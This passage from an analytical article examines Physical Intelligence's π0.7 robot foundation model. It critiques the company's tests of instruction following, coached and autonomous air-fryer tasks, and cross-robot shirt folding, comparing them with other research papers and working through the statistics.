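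In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) score choosing the right action separately from carrying it out. They fine-tuned nine models, including π0.5, on scenes that each allow several tasks. In one scene, the robot had to choose objects by color, size and shape. π0.5 scored 100% for its choices on familiar instructions but 32.4% when the instructions combined the same properties in new ways. Its score for carrying out the action was not much lower, at 24.6%, so most of its failures began with the wrong choice.

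Guo and colleagues found that training a model on varied tasks in the same scene doesn't by itself teach it to understand new instructions, but they did not test π0.7.

### An object for eating soup

Physical Intelligence's training data is so broad that the company finds it hard to tell how new any given instruction is. It therefore wrote some deliberately unusual ones for a robot rearranging objects on an office desk:

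| Standard instructions | Complex instructions |
|---|---|
| "pick up the spoon" | "pick up the object I would use to eat soup" |
| "pick up the grapes" | "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" |
| "put the spoon to the left of the fork" | "pick up the largest bowl on the table" |

In the company's tests, all three models had high success rates with the standard instructions. With the complex ones, π0.7 was clearly better than π0.5 and π0.6, and it improved further with subgoal images. The text gives no numbers here either.

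This test isolates language understanding better than the one in the kitchens and bedrooms. If the grapes are on the largest plate, "pick up the grapes" and "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" require the same movement. A robot that succeeds with the first and fails with the second must be having trouble understanding the words.

Other teams have also found that π0.5 is sensitive to wording. On the simulated tasks in *RoboLab* (2026), its success rate fell from 28.0% with ordinary instructions to 15.3% with vague ones. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a test in which an apple stayed in the same place and only the instruction changed. When told to "put the apple away", π0.5 moved the arm at random before starting the task. It also did worse when the instruction was too detailed.

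Subgoal images probably help because the world model has already worked out that the object for eating soup is a spoon.

### Dishes in the trash

In the company's other two tests, the instructions conflicted directly with the training data. One test involved "bussing", the restaurant term for clearing tables. In the company's recordings of this task, the robot puts trash in a trash bin and dishes in a bussing bin. The test asked it to do the opposite with 12 objects. It earned a point for each of the seven dishes and utensils it put in the trash bin and each of the five pieces of trash it put in the bussing bin.

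A robot that follows its habit perfectly scores 0, so the test detects habits well. But a moderate score would mean little, because choosing a bin at random for each object earns 6 points on average, and putting everything in the trash earns 7, or 58%.

π0.5 and π0.6 struggled with this task, and π0.7 did much better. The movements themselves were mostly familiar, because the robot had picked up similar objects and dropped things into both bins many times. Only the pairing of object and bin was new, so the test mainly shows whether the instruction can override the usual pairing.

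### From the microwave to the fridge

In the other reversed task, the robot had to take a plate of frozen food out of a microwave and put it in a fridge. The training data included a task in which robots moved food from the fridge to the microwave, but the company had collected no data for the opposite direction. The robot could earn six points:

- opening and closing the microwave (2 points)
- opening and closing the fridge (2 points)
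- taking the plate out of the microwave (1 point)
- putting the plate in the fridge (1 point)

The familiar task also involves opening and closing both doors. If the evaluators accepted these steps in any order, a robot could earn four of the six points, or 67%, without touching the plate. So the two points for moving the plate are the real test of whether it followed the instruction.

π0.7 again did much better than the older models, but this time subgoal images were critical for success. Physical Intelligence's explanation is that the world model had learned from an enormous number of web pictures, so it could turn the instruction into a picture of the result even though the robot recordings showed the opposite task.

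If that is right, much of the understanding in this test came from the picture generator. π0.7's backbone also started from a network trained on web pictures and text, and it very likely had enough information to distinguish "from the microwave to the fridge" from the reverse. But Jiang and colleagues found with π0.5 that a network can represent an instruction accurately without acting on it.

π0.7 should be less likely to ignore a subgoal image than a verbal instruction, because the image was more useful for prediction during training. The words often added little to what the network could predict from the current camera pictures, but a subgoal image nearly always added something because it showed where the gripper and the plate would soon be.

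The world model's training, in turn, encouraged it to use words. It started from a network that could edit photographs, and the same photograph of a kitchen can be edited in many ways, so such a network needs the words of the request to determine which edit to make. *ImageWAM* (2026) makes a related argument, that what image-editing models have learned about the connection between language and vision makes them useful for controlling robots.

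The world model's guidance also amplifies the instruction, while π0.7's amplifies only the speed, quality and mistake labels. Fang and colleagues amplified the instruction in π0.5 by comparing it with a second network that received no instruction, which raised π0.5's success rate on new tasks in familiar scenes from 13.2% to 21.7%. A similar method might give π0.7 part of the benefit of subgoal images without a 14-billion-parameter image generator, although 21.7% is still low.

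Predicting images doesn't guarantee that a robot will follow instructions. Jiang and colleagues also tested two models that learn to predict future video frames as well as movements. In simulation, when the researchers named a different object from the usual one, LingBot-VA went for it in 1.8% of attempts and FastWAM, which predicts video only during training, in 0.5%, compared with 13.0% for π0.5. These models had probably learned the same habits from the same narrow data. Physical Intelligence trained its world model on a much broader mix of data, which may protect it from such habits.

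The company's explanation is plausible, but two further experiments would test it more directly. One would use a world model without web training, which should fail if web pictures make the difference. The other would give π0.7 a real photograph of the plate in the fridge instead of a generated picture. If π0.7 did equally well, its trouble would be in connecting the words to the goal rather than in making the movement.

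Even with the pictures, a person or the high-level policy still has to plan the steps, such as opening the fridge before trying to put the plate inside.

### One step at a time

Following single steps matters most for jobs that appear nowhere in the robot's training data, because a person may be able to divide such a job into steps the robot can carry out and talk the robot through them. Physical Intelligence writes that this is harder than it seems, because the robot has to understand detailed instructions and connect them correctly to what is in front of it.

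Habits also make instructions harder to follow, because a new task often looks like a familiar one. Suppose a robot has only ever put dishes into ovens. It may follow "open the oven" and "put the dish in", but push the dish further in when told to "take the dish out". Rewording the instruction helps only if the robot's movements depend on the words.

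## How did it learn to load an air fryer?

Physical Intelligence tried this kind of step-by-step instruction with an air fryer, a countertop oven with a pull-out basket. A two-armed mobile robot had to open the fryer, put a sweet potato in the basket and close it again. The company had recorded no demonstrations of this task, although a few robot recordings in its data showed air fryers in other situations.

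In the experiment, the robot worked first from a one-line instruction, then with a human coach, and finally with a network trained on the coach's recorded instructions to replace the coach.

### A one-line instruction

The prompt for the first attempt was "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". Physical Intelligence writes in its announcement that the robot made a few false starts and did part of the task, but didn't finish it. According to the technical report, simply asking for a long, unfamiliar job such as cooking a sweet potato "would not work". The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* calls the uncoached attempt a failure. Physical Intelligence gives no score for the attempt, so it isn't clear how close the robot came to finishing.

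The company attributes the difficulty to the length of such jobs, which have several stages and take up to five minutes. At 50 commands per second, the robot carries out up to 15,000 commands in that time. The robot also has to work out what to do first, and no recording of the job links the one-line instruction to opening the basket. If the robot starts by picking up the potato, which the instruction mentions first, it can't put the potato in because the fryer is still closed.

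Shorter jobs leave less to work out, and π0.7 could do some new ones from an instruction alone. The company tested four kinds, without having collected data for any of them:

- pressing the plunger of a French press down to the bottom
- picking up a scoop, filling it with rice and pouring the rice into a cooker
- wiping office items, such as a ruler or a pair of headphones, with a cloth
- spinning things with moving parts, such as a desk fan or a set of gears

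π0.7 did well on these, and about equally well with and without subgoal images. The company's chart also includes π0.5 and π0.6, but its text gives no numbers and doesn't say how the older models compared.

The rice job shows that π0.7 can carry out several movements in a row without a coach. It has three steps, worth one point each. A robot can hardly do them in the wrong order, because it can't pour rice it hasn't scooped, and the cooker is already open. The instruction for the air fryer job, however, doesn't mention that the fryer is closed, so the robot has to add the step of opening it.

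### Talking the robot through it

In the company's example of coaching, a person gave the robot five instructions:

1. "grasp the handle of the air fryer with the left hand"
2. "open the air fryer with the left hand"
3. "pick up the sweet potato with the right hand"
4. "put the sweet potato into the air fryer"
5. "close the air fryer"

The coach breaks the unfamiliar task into these five instructions. Each one goes into the subtask line of the prompt and looks much like the subtask labels in the training data.

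The coach also watches the robot. If the gripper slips off the handle, the coach can wait before giving the next instruction or rephrase the last one.

Physical Intelligence coached the robot through two other kitchen jobs as well. It scored all three by task progress:

| Job | Maximum points | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Loading an air fryer | 4 | Opening it, picking up a sweet potato, putting it in, closing the fryer |
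| Unloading an air fryer | 2 | Getting all eight fake fries out of the basket, getting them all onto a plate |
| Toasting a bagel | 7 | Opening a toaster oven, inserting half a bagel, closing the oven, turning the knob, fetching a plate from an overhead cabinet, taking out the toast, putting it on the plate |

The scored part of the first job ends when the air fryer is closed with a sweet potato inside, so physically it is close to putting something in a drawer. The robot gets no points for setting a temperature or switching the fryer on, and nobody checks whether the potato is cooked. The company therefore overstates what it tested when it describes the job as using an air fryer "to cook a sweet potato".

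The bagel is a better test of using an appliance, because the robot has to turn the knob and later serve the toast. But a robot that does everything except turn the knob still earns six of the seven points, or 86%, for serving an untoasted bagel. The rules for the fries, taken literally, are too strict. They give no points to a robot that gets seven of the eight fries onto the plate, because it has neither emptied the basket nor served them all.

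An average score of 75% on the air fryer could mean that the robot always fails to close the basket and so never finishes the job.

π0.7 did much better with coaching on all three jobs than π0.5 and π0.6, whose performance the company describes as very poor. Adding subgoal images improved π0.7's results further, but the text again gives no numbers.

As with the fridge door, a picture can show a grip that the words don't specify. In a five-minute attempt, the world model would make at least 75 sets of pictures, one every four seconds, so the robot gets a lot of guidance beyond the coach's words.

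### Choosing the right words

The company says the older models did poorly because they couldn't follow the coach. This fits their trouble with instructions in unfamiliar kitchens and with reversed chores. The wording could also explain part of the difference. In the apple test from *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, π0.5 was sensitive even to rewordings that kept the meaning, such as "Onto the pan, place the apple."

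Wording may matter most for unfamiliar tasks. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) tested π0 and π0.5 with different phrasings of the same instructions. The best phrasing for each task nearly closed a gap of 21 percentage points between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. With the right wording, the robots could already do much of what they had seemed unable to do.

A coach who has worked with π0.7 will learn which phrasings suit it. If the coaches used the same phrasings with π0.5 and π0.6, the older models were at a disadvantage. Physical Intelligence doesn't say whether coaches could adapt their instructions to each model, or how many wordings they tried before the scored attempts.

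Trying many phrasings of an instruction can also make a robot look better than it is. Suppose ten phrasings each work exactly half the time, and someone tests each of them ten times. By luck alone, the best-scoring phrasing will succeed in about 74% of its tests on average. To find its true success rate, the tester has to test it again. *Rephrase Before You Act* deals with part of this problem by learning general rules about which phrasings a model handles well, then testing those rules on tasks that weren't used to find them.

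If good phrasings do carry over to new tasks, software could reword a user's request before it reaches the robot. That would take little work, since it leaves the robot model unchanged. But rewording can't supply a step the user left out.

### Replacing the coach

A coach has to stand beside the robot for five minutes, but could load the air fryer themselves in a few seconds. The third stage of the experiment therefore matters most to anyone who wants a useful robot.

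In robotics, a hierarchical system has a high-level policy that chooses the steps and a low-level policy that chooses the movements. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes this arrangement.

For the air fryer, the human coach was the high-level policy at first. After several coaching sessions, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a version of π0.7 to do the coach's job. This version puts out text instead of movements. A training example might look like this:

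| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Load a sweet potato into the air fryer |
| Earlier instructions | Grasp the handle; open the air fryer |
| Camera pictures | An open fryer, with the potato still on the counter |
| Text to predict | Pick up the sweet potato with the right hand |

The high-level policy uses the earlier instructions as a memory because some moments in a job look alike. A half-bagel in a closed toaster oven can look much the same before and after the robot turns the knob. If the earlier instructions include "turn the knob", the policy can move on to fetching the plate.

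When the robot works alone, the high-level policy supplies the text instead of the coach. That text goes into π0.7's prompt and also serves as the world model's instruction.

The new network learns which steps the job needs, what order they come in and when to move from one to the next. It doesn't learn how to grip a handle or lower a potato into a basket. Those movements still come from π0.7, which gets no new movement data in this stage:

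| Decision | One-line instruction | Human coach | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which steps to do, and in what order | π0.7 | Coach | High-level policy |
| Which hand to use | π0.7 | Coach, if specified | High-level policy, if specified |
| When to start the next step | π0.7 | Coach | High-level policy |
| How to move the arms and grippers | π0.7 | π0.7 | π0.7 |

So the third stage can't fix a clumsy grasp. If π0.7 drops the potato in a third of its coached attempts, it will probably drop it about as often when the high-level policy gives the same instruction. The coached results are therefore a rough limit on how well the robot can do on its own, unless the high-level policy gives better instructions than the person did.

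The company tested the autonomous system on five jobs: loading the air fryer, unloading it, toasting a bagel, scooping rice, and moving food from the microwave to the fridge. It roughly matched the coached robot on all of them. This is good evidence that a network can learn to coach the robot from records of a human coach's instructions, at least for jobs with a few steps.

The evidence that the coaching records were necessary is weaker. The company says they significantly improved autonomous performance, but its chart compares the autonomous robot with the coached one and doesn't include a high-level policy trained without the records. The rice job adds little here, since π0.7 could already do it without a coach.

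The company also doesn't say whether it ran the autonomous tests in the same kitchen as the coaching sessions. A network that has learned to output "pick up the sweet potato" when given a picture of one particular open fryer might not do so for a different fryer on a different counter. By the third stage, the high-level policy has trained on several examples of the task, so the company's description of these tasks as "fully unseen" is true only of the movements.

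Coaching may not save much time either. π0 needed about an hour of demonstrations for its microwave job. Twelve five-minute coaching sessions would take just as long, and Physical Intelligence says only that it coached the robot "multiple times". The clearer advantage is that a coach doesn't need equipment to steer the arms, or practice using it. Someone who can explain to another person how to use an air fryer could probably coach the robot.

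### How much of the task does the coach solve?

The coach contributes five sentences to a job that may require thousands of movement commands from the robot. Those sentences contain the plan, and the robot couldn't finish the job without it.

Scoring π0.7 with and without a coach on the same four-point scale would be a simple way to measure the coach's contribution. If the uncoached robot usually earns three points, the coach is fixing one mistake, but if it usually earns one, the coach is responsible for most of the result. The company shows a video of the uncoached attempt but doesn't include uncoached scores in its charts.

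Another team's paper, *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect of coaching on two different robot models, both publicly available, in the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa365. These models completed single steps, such as opening a cabinet, in 79% and 86% of attempts. But in longer jobs they often stopped making progress partway through, sometimes with the gripper already at the right object.

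The researchers collected 500 of these stalled situations and restarted the simulation from each. With the original instruction, the robots completed the next step within 320 control steps in about 3% of cases. When the researchers named the correct next step instead, the completion rate rose 4.6-fold. Rewording the original instruction made hardly any difference, and naming the wrong step lowered the chance of finishing the job. So the robots benefited from the information in the new instruction, not just from a change of instruction.

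The right instruction raised the success rate 4.6-fold, but only from about 3% to about 13%, so the robots still failed to complete the next step within that time in roughly 87% of the restarts. This suggests that Tao and colleagues go too far in concluding that the robots had the skills and needed only to be told the next step. The stalled situations came from failed attempts, and many may have been awkward in other ways. For example, a coach's instruction to pick up a mug won't help much if the arm can't reach it from its current position.

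The researchers also replaced the correct answers with a coach that used only camera pictures. This coach was an ordinary vision-language model with no robot training, and it achieved 91% of the improvement that the correct answers had produced. This suggests that a person may not be needed to choose the next step in a household job. But the researchers had already written out the steps for each job, so the coach only had to select the first unfinished one, whereas Physical Intelligence's coaches had to work out the plan.

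Having a coach throughout the job had mixed results. Across 18 long jobs, one of the models succeeded 47.4% of the time alone and 41.9% with the camera-based coach. With the coach, it succeeded in 28.7% of the attempts that had failed without it, or about 15 in every 100 attempts overall. Since the overall success rate still fell, about 21 in every 100 must have gone from success to failure. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since the same robot can succeed once and fail the next time. But the researchers found that the coach sometimes redirected a robot that would have finished the job by itself.

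π0.7's human coaches could presumably tell better when to leave the robot alone. They also had a different job. The models in *CoachSI* had trained on demonstrations of the long jobs, so their coach was reminding them of something. π0.7 had no demonstration of loading an air fryer, and its coach had to provide the order of steps for the first time. For that reason the coach probably accounts for more of π0.7's success than the simulated results alone would suggest.

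Tao and colleagues then used a different method from Physical Intelligence's to remove the coach. They kept the successful coached attempts, replaced the step-by-step instructions with the original one-line instruction, and trained the robot model on them. They updated only the part of the model that predicts what the cameras will show next and left the part that produces movements unchanged.

| Training added to the original model | Success without a coach |
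|---|---|
| None | 47.4% |
| More human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| The robot's own successes, without a coach | 51.9% |
| Coached successes, with a camera-based coach | 56.8% |
| Coached successes, with a coach that had information about the simulated scene | 59.3% |

The coached attempts were more useful than the same amount of human demonstrations, and they included successes in situations where the robot alone had failed. But the researchers had to replace the step-by-step instructions in the training data. When they kept them, the success rate without a coach was 51.7%, about the same as with no coaching at all.

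Something similar might let π0.7 load an air fryer from a one-line instruction, without a second network to choose the steps. Physical Intelligence says future work could explore learning from attempts at a new task, with more detailed coaching.

In the longer term, the robot might not need any coaching. Physical Intelligence suggests that a model could "think through" several ways of doing an unfamiliar job, try one and revise its plan if that fails. A general language model could probably already supply the order of steps for an air fryer, since any instruction manual lists them. It is harder to learn from a manual how to notice that the basket isn't fully open or that the potato is about to roll off the counter.

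An experiment could separate these two parts of coaching by having a computer read the five air fryer instructions to the robot at fixed intervals, whatever the robot was doing. If the robot did nearly as well as with a person, it had mainly been missing the plan. If it did much worse, the coached attempts succeeded largely because the coach was following the robot's progress.

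## How did an industrial robot fold shirts without folding data?

In the T-shirt test, the task and the robot were both familiar and only the combination was new, whereas in the air fryer test the task itself was new. Most of the folding recordings in π0.7's training data come from a small two-armed robot. The data also includes recordings of a pair of UR5e industrial arms doing other jobs, such as putting a small bag into a backpack. Physical Intelligence never recorded the UR5e pair folding laundry, yet π0.7 folded a T-shirt with it in 80% of attempts.

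### Light arms and heavy arms

The small robot's two arms are light, have six joints each and stand at one edge of the table. The UR5e arms are much longer and heavier, and stand at the sides. Both robots grip objects between two parallel fingers, but the grippers and fingers have different shapes. Physical Intelligence says the UR5e pair is hard to control remotely because the heavy arms have a lot of inertia and their Robotiq grippers are relatively imprecise.

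Copying the small robot's movements wouldn't work. Suppose a small arm with two 30 cm segments stretches out fully to grip a sleeve 60 cm from its base. On an arm with two 45 cm segments, the same joint angles would put the gripper 90 cm away, 30 cm past the sleeve. Software can correct for this by copying the gripper's position and calculating new joint angles. But an arm that reaches in from the side may not be able to hold its gripper at the same tilt without bending awkwardly or hitting the other arm.

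The timing would also be wrong. The small robot carries out 50 commands per second and the UR5e carries out 20, so a two-second movement of 100 commands would take the UR5e five seconds. A heavy arm also takes longer to start and stop, so a quick tug that straightens the cloth on the small robot may come too late or pull too far on the UR5e.

Physical Intelligence tested whether skills transfer better when a model gives target positions for the gripper instead of the joints. It found no substantial difference with its older models, so it used joint positions for the main tests. Positioning the gripper correctly is therefore probably not the main difficulty, though the company doesn't report this comparison for π0.7.

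π0.7's sample prompt doesn't name the robot. The model presumably has to recognize it from the camera pictures and joint positions, then move it in the way it learned from that robot's other recordings.

### Six jobs on the wrong robot

Physical Intelligence tested transfer between robots with six jobs, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

| Job | Robots in the recordings | Robot in the test | Result |
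|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several kinds, including mobile, stationary and one-armed | Small two-armed robot | All three models did well |
| Putting a small bag into a backpack | UR5e pair | Small two-armed robot | π0.6 and π0.7 did well, π0.5 very poorly |
| Nesting food containers and stacking their lids | UR5e pair | Small two-armed robot | π0.6 and π0.7 did well, π0.5 very poorly |
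| Putting two shirts into a grocery bag | Small two-armed robot | Single UR5e arm | π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 |
| Folding a towel | Small two-armed robot | UR5e pair | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with subgoal images |
| Folding a T-shirt | Small two-armed robot | UR5e pair | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with subgoal images |

The company's text gives numbers only for the T-shirt, although the company scored the other tasks by points as well. The backpack task, for instance, was worth three points, including one just for picking up the small bag, and π0.5 still did very poorly.

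Table setting was the easiest case because the models could learn what stays the same when several different robots do the job. It is also the weakest evidence of transfer, because the training recordings include stationary robots and the company doesn't explain how those differed from the stationary robot in the test.

Physical Intelligence concludes that its older models fall further behind as the robots become less alike. But the later jobs also involve cloth, which is harder to handle than plastic containers, and the training data contains far less from the UR5e pair than from arms like the small robot's. Either of these, rather than the difference between the two robots, may explain why the older models fell further behind. The company could test this by recording the UR5e pair folding shirts and having a small robot with no folding data try the same job.

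In the grocery bag test, the scoring rules also allow someone to give the robot timed instructions during the attempt. The company doesn't say how often this happened.

### Gripping cloth from above

On the small robot, operators often tilt the gripper so that it presses the cloth against the table before lifting it. With the UR5e pair, π0.7 lowered the gripper vertically instead, which suits those arms better. To put shirts in a grocery bag, the small robot used one arm to hold the bag open and the other to put the shirts in. The single UR5e arm, which has a longer reach, picked up the shirts and put them in the bag without anything holding it open.

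Physical Intelligence writes that the model "discovers" such strategies. With the grocery bag, few other strategies were possible, because the robot had no second arm to hold the bag. The result still shows that π0.7 can do the job in a way that doesn't appear in the recordings of that job.

The vertical grip is more interesting, since the UR5e arms could have tried to tilt their grippers. But π0.7 may have learned this grip from its training data. Operators often tilted the gripper, but not always, so some of the folding recordings may show vertical grips, and the UR5e recordings of other jobs may show many more. If so, π0.7 combined the UR5e's usual way of picking things up with the small robot's sequence of folds. That would be a good example of recombining skills, but "discovers" would be too strong a word for it.

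The company could check this by counting how often the UR5e arms gripped things vertically in the training data. It also had people control the UR5e arms to do the same job, but it doesn't report how those people gripped the shirt. If they also switched to a vertical grip, the shape and position of the arms probably leave few alternatives.

### Showing the result on the new robot

Subgoal images significantly improved folding on the UR5e. Physical Intelligence says the world model can "construct visual analogies between the source and target robots".

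The pictures probably help because the two networks can learn from different recordings. The world model can use the small robot's recordings to learn what a half-folded shirt looks like and where the fingers should be. π0.7 can use recordings of other UR5e jobs to learn how to get the fingers there, because moving a gripper 10 cm to the left takes similar joint movements whether the gripper is over a shirt or a lunch box.

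The company says the world model predicted grips and cloth positions that were reasonable for the UR5e. If it had simply copied the small robot's tilted grip, its pictures would have given π0.7 a poor target.

The 80% success rate is for π0.7 with subgoal images, so the system that the company compared with people included the 14-billion-parameter image generator as well as π0.7. The text doesn't give the success rate without the image generator.

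### Ten operators with no practice

To judge how good 80% is, Physical Intelligence had ten of its operators steer the UR5e pair through the same job. They were among its most experienced 2%, with an average of 375 hours of steering robots. All had extensive experience with the small robot, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e pair. At least some had apparently used the UR5e for other jobs, since the company's chart of their experience includes hours on it, so their position was similar to π0.7's.

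Each operator made three attempts, with no practice before the first. The shirt started flat on the table, and the time limit and scoring were the same as for π0.7. The company told the operators to aim for success.

An attempt could earn six points:

- one point for the first fold, made with both arms
- one point for the second fold, also made with both arms
- one point for the final fold, made with the right arm
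- up to three points for how neat the finished shirt looked, based on a chart

Each fold had to bring the edge of the cloth within five inches (about 13 cm) of the right place. That margin is generous for a T-shirt, but an attempt counted as a success only if it earned all six points. A shirt with three acceptable folds and two points for neatness scored 83% for task progress but counted as a failure.

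| | Operators | π0.7 with subgoal images |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80.6% | 80% |
| Task progress | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| Average points in failed attempts (calculated) | 3.2 of 6 | 1.7 of 6 |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. Successful attempts earn full points, so they contribute 80 percentage points to π0.7's average progress of 85.6%. The other 5.6 percentage points come from the 20% of attempts that failed, which must have averaged 28% progress (5.6 / 20), or 1.7 points. The same calculation for the operators gives 53%, or 3.2 points.

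So π0.7 succeeded about as often as the operators but did worse when it failed. Its average of 1.7 points suggests that many of its failed attempts did not complete all three folds. The operators more often left the shirt at least partly folded, or folded but untidy.

### How good is the evidence for a tie?

Physical Intelligence reports 30 attempts, three by each of ten operators. But 24 successes out of 30 would be 80.0%, and 25 would be 83.3%, so 30 attempts can't produce a success rate of 80.6%. Averaging the ten operators' success rates doesn't explain the figure, because that gives the same result when everyone makes three attempts. The progress figure doesn't fit either, since 163 of 180 points is 90.6% and 164 is 91.1%.

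Both figures fit 31 attempts, since 25 successes out of 31 is 80.6% and 169 points out of 186 is 90.9%. Perhaps one operator made a fourth attempt and the company counted it. One extra attempt hardly affects the comparison, but it means the published description of the study is slightly wrong.

The company doesn't say how many attempts π0.7 made. The reported scores could come from 15 attempts (12 successes and 77 of 90 points), 30 attempts (24 successes and 154 of 180 points), or some larger number of attempts.

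With so few attempts, luck matters a lot. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result:

| Result | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Operators, if 25 of 31 | 80.6% | 64% to 91% |
| π0.7, if 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| π0.7, if 12 of 15 | 80% | 55% to 93% |

The operators' interval should be wider, because it was calculated as if every attempt were independent. Someone who is good with the UR5e is likely to do well in all three attempts, so three attempts by one person are less informative than one attempt each by three people.

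Even if π0.7 made 30 attempts, its true success rate could be about 20 percentage points above or below the operators'. The study therefore rules out a very large gap but can't show that the rates are equal. If the true rates were 90% for the operators and 80% for π0.7, the robot would fail twice as often, but the company would need about 200 attempts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

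Tests that large are possible, at least for simpler jobs. *SkelWAM* (2026) tested transfer to ten robots with 1,000 attempts and reports an overall success rate of 43.3%, with a narrow interval of 40.3% to 46.4%. On the UR5e, one of the hardest cases, the rate was 13%.

The comparison also depends on how much practice people get. Only ten of the attempts were an operator's first. By the third attempt, each operator had already tried to fold two shirts with the UR5e pair, while π0.7 learned nothing between attempts. If the operators improved, their success rate on the first attempt was below 80.6%, and π0.7 may have beaten it. The company could settle this by publishing separate results for the first, second and third attempts.

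With a few hours of practice, however, the operators would probably do much better than 80.6%. Physical Intelligence calls its study "the strongest possible baseline", but practiced operators would be a stronger one. They would also be more relevant to a laundry, whose staff would fold many more than three shirts.

The study measures how well people can fold a shirt by operating a pair of heavy robot arms, which the company itself considers hard to steer. It doesn't compare robots with people folding shirts by hand, which nearly anyone can do reliably. The company doesn't report how long the operators or π0.7 took.

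Having π0.7 fold a flattened shirt on the small robot, and scoring it with the same six points, would show more directly how much the model loses by switching robots. The laundry tests on that robot aren't comparable because the shirt starts in a basket and the robot also has to put it on a pile.

### Transfer in other laboratories

Another team's results support the finding that π0.5 transfers poorly between robots. In *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), the team trained several models on recordings of a Piper robot doing five tasks, including putting objects in a drawer and closing a laptop, then tested them on a similar robot, Piper-X. π0.5 averaged 17% task progress, and the team's own model averaged 63%.

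The team's explanation is that π0.7 gets a description of the robot's joints and how they connect, while π0.5 gets no direct information about the arm. Piper and Piper-X have the same cameras and the same number of joints, so a model can't use these to tell them apart. The UR5e pair should be easier for π0.7 to distinguish from the small robot because the two robots look so different. But the comparison may also favor π0.7 because it had learned other jobs on Piper-X. The team doesn't report whether π0.5 had too.

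In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) studied which recordings from other robots help a robot learn. (Finn also worked on π0.7.) They considered transfer without data from the target robot "impractically difficult", so they combined 50 demonstrations for each target robot with recordings from other robots. All their models started from π0.5.

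More varied recordings raised success rates by an average of 17 percentage points when the camera angle or surroundings were new, but only from 42% to 44% when the shape of the arm or gripper changed. In the tests with different arms and grippers, paired recordings, which show two robots doing the same task with the same objects, beat unpaired recordings by an average of 23 points.

This seems to conflict with π0.7's success, since Physical Intelligence doesn't mention pairing its recordings. One possible explanation is that π0.7's data contains many loose pairs by accident. For example, it includes several kinds of robots setting tables, which could help the model learn how one robot's movements correspond to another's. Subgoal images may also help with this, because they show what a step from one robot's recordings should look like on another. Yang and colleagues also added the other robots'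 recordings only during fine-tuning, while π0.7 trained on them throughout.

Controlling a robot that appears nowhere in the training data is harder. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) trained a model's backbone to describe movements in ordinary words, such as "move forward 5 cm", instead of predicting FAST tokens. Such a phrase means the same for any arm, whatever its joints. As in π0.7, a separate action expert produced the commands that moved the robot.

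The model succeeded in more than half of its attempts on average when tested on three unfamiliar one-armed robots, with two tasks per robot and 20 attempts per task. A model with the same design and data but with FAST tokens did about half as well, and publicly available models, including π0.5, failed completely.

The robots in these tests were newer to the model than the UR5e pair was to π0.7, but the jobs were easier, such as picking up a flat towel and putting it in a basket. Zha and colleagues still needed demonstrations on the target robot for folding a towel.

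Physical Intelligence's shirt result falls between these cases because the job was difficult, but π0.7 had already learned to control the robot. The company does not claim that π0.7 could fold a shirt with arms it had never controlled. For customers who want to use its models on their own robots, it still describes a cycle of recording demonstrations, fine-tuning, testing, and using the failures to decide what to record next.

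## Were these tasks really new to the model?

Physical Intelligence could say exactly which recordings were missing for the T-shirt task, because it knew which robots its operators had used to fold laundry. This is harder for the air fryer task, because the training data also includes public datasets and videos of people, and a useful movement may appear in a recording whose label doesn't mention air fryers.

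### What the company found

To find out where the robot had learned what an air fryer is, Physical Intelligence searched the training data. It found two episodes that it had recorded in a home. It also found data of a Franka robot arm handling an air fryer, which came from DROID, a public dataset of tabletop tasks.

The company describes both home episodes as a robot closing an air fryer. The label "push the frying basket into the airfryer" fits this description. The other episode is labeled "put the basket of the airfryer on the leftmost side of the counter", which isn't closing. Perhaps the robot also closed the air fryer in that episode and the label covers only part of what it did.

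The count of two relevant episodes therefore includes only the company's own recordings. It leaves out DROID, and the company doesn't say how many DROID episodes it found. It may also leave out videos of people. In the technical report, Physical Intelligence doesn't describe the search but writes that similar appliances appear in other contexts in "human data and external datasets".

The company says these episodes look "quite different" from what its robot did. The Decoder disagreed after looking at the DROID clip in the company's video. In the clip, the arm opens the air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato.

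The four scored steps of the test can be set against these recordings:

| Scored step | Home episodes | DROID clip |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the air fryer | None described | The Franka arm opens the drawer |
| Picking up the sweet potato | None described | The arm handles a bottle |
| Putting it in the basket | None described | The arm puts the bottle inside |
| Closing the air fryer | A robot pushes the basket in | None described |

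So every step at least roughly resembles something in the recordings, but no recording, as described, shows the whole job. The robots also differ, since the Franka is a single arm with seven joints, while the test robot has two six-joint arms and used one hand for the fryer and the other for the potato. The company doesn't say which robot closed the air fryer in the home episodes.

### Drawers and videos of people

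The search may have missed the recordings that mattered most. For a robot arm, using an air fryer with a pull-out basket is much like using a small drawer with a handle. The training instructions shown in Physical Intelligence's announcement include "open the drawer", and the company had already tested π0.5 on putting unfamiliar objects into a drawer. π0.7 very likely learned from many recordings of robots, including some like the one in the test, opening drawers and putting things in them.

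If so, the robot could have learned the movements from drawers. It still had to recognize that this appliance opens like one, and it could have learned that from the few air fryer episodes or from web images. Physical Intelligence thinks the knowledge probably came from both robot episodes and pre-training on web images and text.

Videos of people are another possible source. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested robots in four kinds of situations that appeared only in human data. The human data helped only when the model had already trained on enough varied robot data, and π0.7 may well have done so. If so, a video of someone loading an air fryer would be a closer precedent than either home episode, because it would show the whole job in order. The company doesn't say whether its search included videos of people.

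### The "remixing" reply

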